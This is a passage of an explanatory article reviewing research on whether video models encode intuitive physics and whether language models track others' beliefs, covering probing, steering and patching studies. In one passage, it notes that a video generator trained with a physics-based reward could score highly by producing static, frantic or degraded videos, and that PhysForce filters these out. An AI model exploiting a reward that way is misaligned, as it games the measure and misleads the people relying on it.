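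V-JEPA was also much better at some properties than others. It did well when objects vanished or changed shape, but on GRASP it did no better than untrained networks at detecting impossible collisions, objects passing through each other or changes of colour. For each property, Garrido and colleagues reported the score from the number of past frames that worked best. They found that fixing this number lowered V-JEPA's scores only slightly, but *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports only 50.7 percent for the original V-JEPA on GRASP with a fixed two frames of context, and 57.8 percent for its own version.

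### With and without a brick

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, with photorealistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay out of sight for longer. Each scene has four videos. In two videos of one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path with a brick in the way. In one, the ball hits the brick and changes course, which is possible. In the other, it passes straight through, which isn't. The remaining two videos have no brick, so carrying straight on is possible and changing course isn't. A model therefore can't do well just by predicting one of the two paths better than the other.

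| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

V-JEPA scored almost perfectly on the simple animations but lost nearly all of that success on these videos. Limited memory may be part of the reason, since the model processes three or four seconds at a time and these videos last about ten. The Gemini score is from 2025, so it is weak evidence about current chatbots.

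### A small part of the picture

Other tests judge the videos that a model generates. Physics-IQ gives a model the beginning of a filmed experiment and compares the model's continuation with what really happened. In these tests, how realistic a video looked was only weakly related to whether its physics was right, as *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) notes.

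Most video generators use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) points out that a video can look real as long as its motion is statistically similar to motion in the training videos. A model can achieve this without representing gravity as a constant acceleration or solid objects as impenetrable. A physical mistake can also affect very little of the picture. A ball 40 pixels wide covers about 0.14 percent of a 1280 × 720 frame. If a generator draws it below a shelf instead of on top, only about 0.3 percent of the pixels are wrong, so an error measure that counts every pixel equally will increase very little. Blurry grass across half the frame would increase it far more.

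Video models can also get motion wrong when conditions differ from those in their training data. Esmati and colleagues cite experiments in which larger diffusion models still couldn't extend simple mechanics beyond that data and instead imitated the nearest example they had seen. A generator trained only on slow balls might therefore slow down a fast one.

V-JEPA's prediction error can help correct video generators. *PhysForce* (2026) cites studies that used the error as a reward and found it raised Physics-IQ scores and people's ratings of plausibility across several generators. It worked better than rewards based on reconstructing pixels or on a vision-language model's judgement. So the error carries some useful information about physics. But *PhysForce* adds filters to its own version of the reward to exclude videos that are static, too frantic or visually degraded, because a generator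 could otherwise score highly by producing them.

### A third of the way in

Joseph and colleagues looked for representations of physics in the encoders of VideoMAEv2 and three sizes of V-JEPA 2. At every layer, they trained a linear probe to tell possible IntPhys videos from impossible ones. In V-JEPA 2, the probes did little better than guessing in the early layers. About a third of the way through the network, their accuracy rose sharply to between 85 and 95 percent. It peaked in the middle third and declined towards the output. Accuracy rose similarly in the largest VideoMAEv2, but not reliably in the smaller ones.

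The researchers tested which physical variables appear at this point by generating short videos of a single ball. In some, it moved in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds, and in others it accelerated. Probes could read the ball's speed and the size of its acceleration from the earliest layers, but they could reliably read its direction only from the one-third point onward. Probes for detecting shuffled frames also improved there, but probes for counting objects or classifying still images didn't. The transition therefore seems to concern how events fit together over time.

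A physics engine stores an object's velocity as two or three numbers and reuses them in every calculation. V-JEPA 2 instead spreads the direction of motion across many neurons, each of which responds most to one direction, and together they cover the full circle. A linear probe could still recover the direction until researchers had removed 40 to 50 separate features.

Steering also required pushing along many probe directions at once. Joseph and colleagues tried to make a probe read balls moving in all eight directions as moving in one chosen direction. Before the change, the reading was off by 83 degrees on average. Pushing along only a few probe directions left it off by more than 50 degrees, but using 20 probes together reduced the error to 12 degrees. They took the readings with a separate probe fitted to different videos, so the result doesn't depend on one probe's quirks. They did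 not test whether V-JEPA 2 then predicted that the ball would continue in the new direction.

They also found that some attention heads near the transition attend mostly to nearby patches of the picture and nearby moments. The table shows how blocking this local attention in those layers affected the probes. One time step is two frames.

| Attention blocked | Direction, R² | Possible or impossible | Classifying still images |
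|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Within 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

The network evidently needs local attention to build the information that the probes read. This is causal evidence about how the information arises, not about what the network later does with it. Some of the interventions were also drastic. A clip has only eight time steps, so blocking attention to everything within three steps leaves a patch near the middle with just one step to attend to.

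The table also shows that blocking can harm one ability much more than the other. Blocking nearby moments reduced the judgement about possibility almost to guessing but left direction fairly readable. Blocking nearby patches and moments together had nearly the opposite effect. Joseph and colleagues also found that the probes for direction and for possibility used almost perpendicular parts of the activations, with no more overlap than random ones would have. They conclude that the encoder has separate codes for separate tasks instead of one set of reusable variables.

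The lack of overlap is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A ball can move in a physically impossible way whether it is rolling left or right, so even a program that calculated possibility from velocity would store the velocity separately from the result of a collision check. Perpendicular codes rule out a single variable for both direction and possibility, but the encoder could still be using direction to work out whether an event is possible.

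### With the frames out of order

In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (June 2026), Punzo, Caselli and colleagues compared three kinds of pretraining: predicting encodings (V-JEPA), filling in pixels (VideoMAE) and generating video by diffusion (LTX-Video). They kept the networks fixed and trained several kinds of probe. The most powerful, an attentive probe, could compare different moments in a video.

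They used IntPhys 2 and a set of paired videos called MVP. An IntPhys 2 scene counted as correct only if the probe rated both possible videos as more plausible than both impossible ones. A random ranking would do this 17 percent of the time. In MVP, the probe had to get both videos in a pair right, so guessing would score 25 percent. The table gives the best layer's average score for the largest version of each model.

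| | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4% | 64.7% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 94.4% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6% | 58.8% | 43.2% | 92.5% |
| VideoMAE | 31.4% | 73.9% | 35.8% | 91.9% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 51.0% | 58.8% | 36.0% | 89.9% |
| LTX-Video | 49.7% | 48.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% |

No kind of pretraining was consistently best. The IntPhys 2 results come from only 51 test scenes, and V-JEPA 2's score varied a lot between training runs. Still, models that fill in pixels seem to contain about as much of this information as V-JEPA does. VideoMAEv2's poor result in the earlier surprise test therefore doesn't show that it had learned nothing about physics, because a trained probe could find information that its prediction error didn't reveal.

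The attentive probe is powerful enough that it may have computed part of the answer itself. Punzo and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the training labels within each pair or scene, and the scores fell to about chance. This control is weaker than Hewitt and Liang's because the shuffled labels had no pattern that could carry over to new videos, so any probe would have failed. Training the same probe on an untrained network would be a better check.

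In a more informative control, Punzo and colleagues put the frames in random order. V-JEPA's attentive probe still got 72 percent of the MVP pairs right, and V-JEPA 2.1's score on IntPhys 2 didn't change. Repeating a single frame greatly lowered every model's score. Some of what the probes read must therefore come from several frames but not from their order. For example, a probe could detect that a ball is present in some frames and missing from others without representing where it went. Punzo and colleagues say their results show what information is accessible, not whether the models use it.

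Esmati and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about diffusion models. They ran three generators backwards, from a real video towards the noise that would have produced it, and probed the generators' states along the way. Averaged over IntPhys and InfLevel, linear probes on one generator, WAN, were right 81 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the smallest V-JEPA 2 that Joseph and colleagues had studied. Probes on the compressed video that the generators take as input did no better than guessing, so the generators must compute the information themselves.

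The disagreement may partly come from how researchers obtain the states. When Esmati and colleagues ran WAN backwards in 20 steps instead of 100, the probes' accuracy fell from 82 to 57 percent, although the reconstructed videos still looked much like the originals. The two studies also scored their probes differently, and LTX-Video was the only generator both used.

To test whether WAN uses information about physical plausibility as well as containing it, Esmati and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time while the model generated videos. Probes had predicted plausibility best from layer 22 of 30, but the finished videos got the lowest plausibility scores from the probes when the noise was in layers 3 to 5. The layer where information is easiest to read is not necessarily the one that most affects the result. However, noise in an early layer can spoil a video in many ways, so this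 is only partial evidence that the generator uses a representation of physics.

### Adding the probe's own direction

In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) tried to change what a video encoder represents about physics. Alam trained a probe at layer 5 of a small VideoMAE, and it detected impossible videos with 70 percent accuracy. Probes at the first layer did almost as well, so this network had no sharp transition across layers. Alam then pushed the activations along the probe's direction, which raised the average probability of "impossible" from 0.6 to 1. Pushing the opposite way lowered it to 0.

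This was bound to happen, because the same probe supplied the direction and measured the effect. Before it converts its score to a probability, the probe calculates w·h + b, where h is the list of activations. A push of strength α along the probe's direction gives

w·(h + αw/‖w‖) + b = w·h + b + α‖w‖,

so a large enough α will produce whichever answer the researcher wants. The same would be true of a probe trained on coin tosses.

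Alam also reports that pushes in layers 6 to 11 had no effect, and takes this as evidence that the representation of physics is localised at layer 5 and earlier. But the probe reads layer 5, which the network computes before layers 6 to 11, so pushes there couldn't have changed the reading. The study therefore confirms that a probe can read something about physical plausibility, but doesn't show that VideoMAE uses it. A better test would look at VideoMAE's own output, the missing pixels it fills in. If a push towards "impossible" made it draw a ball halfway through a wall, that would be good evidence that VideoMAE uses what the probe reads.

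### A platform or an opening

Two readings fit most of this evidence. Joseph and colleagues think the encoders have a distributed code that is good enough for physical prediction but doesn't resemble a physics engine. The other reading is that the models have learned how things usually move, and that their predictions go wrong when the same motion occurs in circumstances where it should be impossible.

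*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) reports an experiment from November that helps to separate them. The researchers simulated a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In half of the videos the sphere stopped at the height of the platform, and in the other half it kept falling. For each of 256 arrangements of the scene, they gave V-JEPA 2 the first 12 frames and compared its prediction with the remaining 36.

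| | Sphere stops | Sphere keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| Opening | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the sphere stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it. A researcher who tested only openings would have concluded that the model detects impossible events, while one who tested only platforms would have concluded the opposite. When Hristov and colleagues used a single error threshold to classify videos as impossible, they misclassified about 69 percent of the possible videos, including every one in which the sphere landed on a platform.

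Other changes unrelated to physical laws also affected the error. In a separate set of videos, repeating one still frame usually gave a higher error than the real clip, while tinting the whole clip lowered the error. In DINO-WM, which also takes a robot's actions as input, changing the colour raised the error about 16 times as much as giving the model the wrong action.

These results favour the second reading for V-JEPA 2's prediction error, but they cover only one kind of simple scene, and predicting 36 frames from 12 is demanding. They also don't show that the network lacks information about physics. In the same study, a linear probe on V-JEPA 2 distinguished possible from impossible IntPhys 2 videos with 58 percent accuracy, slightly better than guessing. V-JEPA 2's predictions were also accurate enough to guide robot arms in picking up unfamiliar objects, so what it encodes supports some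 physical tasks, at least when it gets a new camera image after each movement.

A stronger experiment would use activation patching on the platform and opening scenes. A researcher would copy the activations that represent the platform into a run in which the sphere is above an opening, then check whether the model's prediction changes from falling to stopping. The reverse patch should change the prediction from stopping to falling. If both patches worked for speeds, materials and camera angles unlike those in training, the model would be using a representation of support to predict what happens, even if that representation was spread across many activations. If the model predicted the usual motion regardless of the patch, the second reading would be right. The experiment needs a model that predicts both scenes correctly before any patching, and V-JEPA 2 doesn't yet appear to be one.

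## Do language models represent what other people believe?

To predict what a person will do, a model has to represent what the person believes, which can't be observed directly. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend theory of mind, and they have tested for it with short stories since the 1980s. In one such story, Maria puts a key in a drawer while Tom watches, then leaves the room. While she is gone, Tom moves the key to a shelf. The person being tested has to say where Maria will look first when she comes back for the key.

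She will look in the drawer, because she didn't see Tom move the key. Working this out requires keeping track of what each person believes as well as what is true.

| Event | Where the key is | Where Maria believes it is | Where Tom believes it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria puts the key away | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer |
| Maria leaves | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer |
| Tom moves the key | Shelf | Drawer | Shelf |

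An event changes a person's belief only if that person sees it or learns of it some other way, so a model has to track beliefs separately from the state of the world. A model that tracked only the state of the world would answer "shelf", where the object is now, instead of "drawer", where Maria believes it is. But a model could also get "drawer" from a heuristic, such as always naming the place where the object isn't, so one right answer is weak evidence that it represents Maria's belief.

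### A bag of popcorn

*Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) tested several language models on 40 false-belief tasks. Models from before 2020 solved almost none. A version of GPT-3 from January 2022 solved 70 percent, about as many as six-year-old children do, and GPT-3.5 did better. In one story, Sam finds a bag that is labeled "chocolate" but full of popcorn, and she can't see inside. GPT-3.5 gave a 99 percent probability to "chocolate" as what Sam believes is in the bag.

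Within weeks, Ullman made small changes to the same stories that removed any reason for the false belief (*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, 2023). GPT-3.5 mostly still gave the old answer. The last row of the table comes from a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box.

| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's answer | Probability |
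|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam can't read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told her it holds popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| The question is about Mark instead of John | Mark thinks the cat is in the basket | 99% |

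Mark moved the cat himself, so the last answer is what the model would give if it were simply naming the wrong place. Tiny details of the text also mattered. When the bag was transparent and the prompt ended by saying what Sam loves eating, GPT-3.5 favoured "popcorn", but with one extra space earlier in the prompt it favoured "chocolate".

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than the average score. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers.

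Kosinski then made the test much stricter. In the revised version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, each task has a false-belief story, three controls in which the character's belief is true, and a reversed copy of all four. A model answers two prompts about each of the eight stories and solves the task only if all 16 answers are right. GPT-3.5 solved 20 percent of the tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75 percent. If errors were independent, GPT-4 would have answered about 98 percent of the prompts correctly. One of the controls closely resembles Ullman's trusted friend, and in the popcorn story GPT-4 passed it almost every time.

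Ullman had assumed that the alterations wouldn't matter to anyone with a theory of mind. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. People and models made almost no mistakes on standard false-belief stories, including newly written ones. The GPT models did badly on altered stories, as Ullman had found, but the 757 people who tried these stories also failed on half of the alterations. Failing an altered story therefore doesn't by itself show a lack of theory of mind. The failure might not even concern beliefs. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) found in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* that models often failed on transparent containers because they didn't infer that someone who can see through a container will recognise what is in it.

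Strachan and colleagues also showed that a test score can understate or overstate a model's ability. In one of their stories, Lisa tells her friend Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, not realising that Jill has just bought them. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually replied that the story didn't make this clear, but it was right every time when asked whether it was more likely that she knew or didn't know. LLaMA2-70B scored higher than people on the original form of the question, where the correct answer was always no, apparently because it tended to say that characters didn't know things.

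### Using a belief

Strong models now handle simple stories well. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors on short texts in which a character sees one event but misses another. Models of that generation still struggled with harder tests. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes ExploreToM, a program that searches for stories that models get wrong. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B did only slightly better than chance on these stories. Training on more of them raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points, but Ullman had warned that a program that generates test stories would also teach models to pass the test without showing what they had learned.

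In most of these tests, the model reads about other people and answers questions. It may do worse when it has to take someone's beliefs into account while doing something else. The same survey describes a test in which models played characters and wrote down their thoughts before each line of dialogue. Even strong models did worse than people, particularly on false beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) asked people and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, to persuade someone whose beliefs and preferences they first had to find out. People did better, but o1-preview outperformed them when the preferences were supplied in advance, so planning wasn't its main difficulty.

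*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could use actions to give another character a belief, for instance by arranging what that character sees. Models did worse on these goals than on goals about the physical world. People usually have more trouble with beliefs about beliefs than with plain beliefs, but the newer models did about equally well on both. Of the older failures, the one with the best evidence of lasting into 2026 is that models can answer a question about a belief more reliably than they can act on one.

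### Oat milk or almond milk

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for beliefs in the activations of Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one of their stories, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. After each version, the researchers added a statement about what the pitcher contains. They trained linear probes on the activations of attention heads to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor would believe it.

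| | "The pitcher contains almond milk" | "The pitcher contains oat milk" |
|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | True; Noor agrees | False; Noor disagrees |
| Noor doesn't see the swap | True; Noor disagrees | False; Noor agrees |

Many heads encoded whether the statement was true, but a linear probe could read Noor's view with more than 80 percent accuracy from only a small group in the middle layers. As the table suggests, there may be so few because Noor's view depends on the combination of the statement and what she saw, while the truth depends only on the statement. No weighted sum of those two facts gets all four cases right, for the same reason that a linear probe couldn't turn "mine" and "yours" into black and white on the Othello board. If a linear probe can read Noor's view, the network must already have combined the two facts.

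The researchers then steered the model along the direction for "Noor agrees, but it's false". Accuracy rose from 33 to 66 percent on new stories with a false belief, but fell from 95 to 85 percent on stories with a true belief. Steering along random directions changed almost nothing.

Some of this gain could come from a general push away from the truth, which would raise accuracy on false beliefs and lower it on true ones. But the share of stories where Mistral got both versions right also rose, from 31 to 58 percent. The push was the same for both versions, so it couldn't have added information about which one the model was reading. The model must have had that information already and failed to use it. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47 to 74 percent, but the share of stories with both versions right rose only from 37 to 38 percent. The push away from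 the truth seems to explain most of the effect in that model.

### Looking back for the beer

A probe can find a belief without showing how the network computed it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced the steps in Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers. It tested the model on stories simpler than Maria's. In one, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model should answer "beer" when asked what Bob believes the bottle contains, and "unknown" when asked the same about the cup, because Bob didn't see Carla fill it.

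The model answers in five steps:

1. It marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are all first.
2. At the word "beer", it stores the marks "first character" and "first container" next to the mark "first drink". The first two act as an address.
3. When it reads the question, it copies the marks for Bob and the bottle to the last token, where they act as a pointer.
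4. Attention finds the address that matches the pointer and brings back the mark stored there, "first drink".
5. Attention uses that mark as a new pointer, finds the first drink, and brings back the word "beer".

Prakash and colleagues call steps 4 and 5 lookbacks. To decide how much weight a position gets, attention multiplies each number in that position's list by the matching number in the current position's list and adds the results. A higher total means more weight. In a toy version, let 1 mean first and −1 mean second. The address at "beer" is (1, 1) and the address at "coffee" is (−1, −1). The pointer for Bob and the bottle is also (1, 1), so "beer" scores 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 and "coffee" scores −2, and softmax gives "beer" 98 percent of the attention. The pointer for Bob and the cup is (1, −1), so both drinks score 0 and neither stands out, as should happen when Bob has no belief about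 the cup.

The best evidence for this account comes from a patching experiment that separates the mark from the word. In the first story, the first drink is beer and the second is coffee, and the correct answer to what Carla believes the cup contains is "coffee". A second story mentions Carla first and gives her cup tea, so the correct answer is "tea", the first drink. The researchers copy the activations at the last token from the tea story into the coffee story. If they copy them after layer 56, the model answers "tea" in all 80 test cases, since it has already retrieved the word. If they copy them between layers 34 and 52, the model answers "beer". That answer is wrong for both stories, but it is what the model should produce if the copied activations hold only "first drink", because beer is the first drink in the coffee story.

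A further experiment adds a sentence saying that Bob can see what Carla does, so he should now believe that the cup contains coffee. The researchers patched activations from this version into one where he can't see her. Patching the added sentence in layers 10 to 23 changed the answer from "unknown" to "coffee". Patching the question changed it only after layer 31. In the layers between, neither patch worked alone, but the two together did. A lookback would produce this gap, because the address and the pointer don't match if only one of them is changed. The model appears to retrieve the mark for Carla in this step, but this is less certain.

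These experiments test less of theory of mind than the word "belief" suggests. The prompt stated the rule that characters form beliefs only by acting or by observing an action, so the model didn't have to know it already. The main stories also test ignorance more than false belief, because each container only ever holds one drink. Maria's story is harder because the key moves, and the model has to identify the old location as the one she believes. Prakash and colleagues repeated some of their tests on stories like Noor's, where the contents change. They found similar steps in similar layers, but they call this evidence preliminary.

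### One place for blue and red

Steele and colleagues studied texts in which a character's belief about an object differs from the truth. For example, Anna believes that a cup is blue, but it is really red. The model should answer "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked what color the cup really is. The experiments used three models with about 7 billion weights each.

A small part of the activations held the colour of the answer. Copying that part from another text changed the answer to that text's colour. Some beliefs were stated and others had to be inferred from what a character had seen, but directions fitted to one kind mostly worked on the other. These directions also changed the answers to questions about reality almost as strongly, so this part of the activations doesn't mark the colour as a belief.

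A different part, at the position of the question, determined which of the two colours the model gave. When the researchers copied in that part from a question about reality in another text, the model switched from Anna's colour to the real one in the original text, rather than the colour from the other text. The directions for selecting beliefs were nearly perpendicular to those for selecting reality.

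Steele and colleagues' result fits better with a single store of values, which the model reads differently depending on whose view the question is about, than with separate representations of the world for the model and for Noor, which Zhu and colleagues' result might suggest. The two results are compatible, since Zhu's probes read the activations after a statement about the pitcher, when the model could already have looked up the right value and compared it with the statement. Steele and colleagues report in a companion paper that the same arrangement handles fiction, the past and what might have been. If so, the models don't have a separate mechanism for minds, though a general mechanism could still contribute to theory of mind. The texts came from only a few templates, which limits how far the result applies.

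### No direct flights to Hawaii

The most important person for a chatbot to model is its user. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) explains why training on text might teach a model about people. If a document starts listing evidence that rutabagas are sentient, a model has to predict what else someone with that belief would probably believe in order to continue the text plausibly, whether or not the belief is true.

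In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for representations of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in a Llama 2 chatbot. They trained linear probes on thousands of conversations in which a language model played a particular kind of user. The probes identified these attributes correctly 94 to 98 percent of the time on invented conversations not used in training.

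The researchers steered the chatbot using directions from a second set of probes. For each attribute, they asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on that attribute, and steered the chatbot towards each of two contrasting kinds of user. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the kind of user 93 to 100 percent of the time. Some effects were unexpected. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers set the user's status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

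They then built a dashboard that displayed the four readings beside the chat and let the user change them. Nineteen people tried it. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78 percent of the time on average. Labeling every participant an adult woman with a degree would have been right more often, at least 82 percent of the time, because all the participants had degrees, at least 17 were adults under 65, and 11 were women. The readings were less accurate for women than for men, at 59 percent against 70 percent over all turns.

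But even when a reading was wrong about the person, it could still match how the chatbot represented them. One man noticed that the dashboard listed him as a woman while the chatbot was suggesting dresses. When the same man set the status to low, his ten-day itinerary for the Maldives shrank to eight days. Three people got longer or more detailed answers after they set the gender to male. Along with the steering results, this is good evidence that the chatbot used the information the probes were reading.

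Later work suggests that models also infer things that users haven't mentioned, as when Claude Opus 4.6 assumed that people writing in English were native Russian speakers. However, all of these are facts about a person rather than the person's beliefs. None of this work tests whether a chatbot keeps track of a user's mistaken belief throughout a conversation, for example that a meeting is on Tuesday.

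### What people would do

The false-belief task is famous, so models have probably read many versions of it. Kosinski wrote new stories to deal with this, as did Strachan and colleagues, but a new story can still have a familiar plot. The patching results are better evidence against memorisation, because no memorised story would make a model answer "beer" when the activations come from a story about tea.

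A probe or a model might also rely on the wording of a story. Steele and colleagues asked a model with 3 billion weights what one character thought another believed. It was right 94 percent of the time when the text mentioned only one colour, since it could just repeat that colour, but only 28 percent of the time when the text mentioned two. The researchers therefore used two colours in the tests where copying could have produced the right answer, and varied their order. People may rely on wording as well. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* points out that if word statistics predicted people's answers to false-belief stories, experience of language might be enough to produce theory of mind. A 2026 study of 41 open models, which Steele and colleagues cite, found that larger models were more sensitive to what a character knew, but that word statistics didn't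 fully explain how people answered.

Ullman also raised an objection that would apply even to a model that passed every test. People judge whether something has a mind partly by the process behind its behaviour, so a test that provides good evidence about a child could be poor evidence about a machine. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that researchers should rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, as they do with animals. The lookback experiments begin to answer both objections because they examine the process itself. The process they identified is more systematic than word association, but it works out what follows from a short story, and no one has shown that it also predicts real people.

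People often don't give the answer that follows logically from a story about someone's beliefs. In a story used in one study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Alice puts her violin in a blue container and goes out. Her sister moves it to a red one and rearranges the containers. Alice should look in the blue container, but only 59 to 71 percent of people said she would. GPT-5, asked to predict how people would answer, predicted 80 to 85 percent. In about half of its written reasoning, it cited studies in which 80 to 90 percent chose the original container. It was relying on results from a different task, since those studies usually had two containers and this one had four. People chose the blue container less often than GPT-5 predicted because their own knowledge of where the violin was affected their answers, but GPT-5 mentioned this effect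 in only 15 to 21 percent of cases.

When researchers probe a network for an Othello board or a planet's orbit, the moves or the laws of motion determine the right answer. In a story about Maria, the right answer is what she ought to believe given what she saw, but a real Maria might have forgotten the drawer or guessed that Tom tidies up. *EnactToM* (2026) cites experiments in which even adults who can see a situation from a partner's side fall back on their own view under mental load. Researchers can ask people what they believe or watch what they do, but both are only evidence about the belief. If a probe's result disagreed with a person's own account, either could be wrong.
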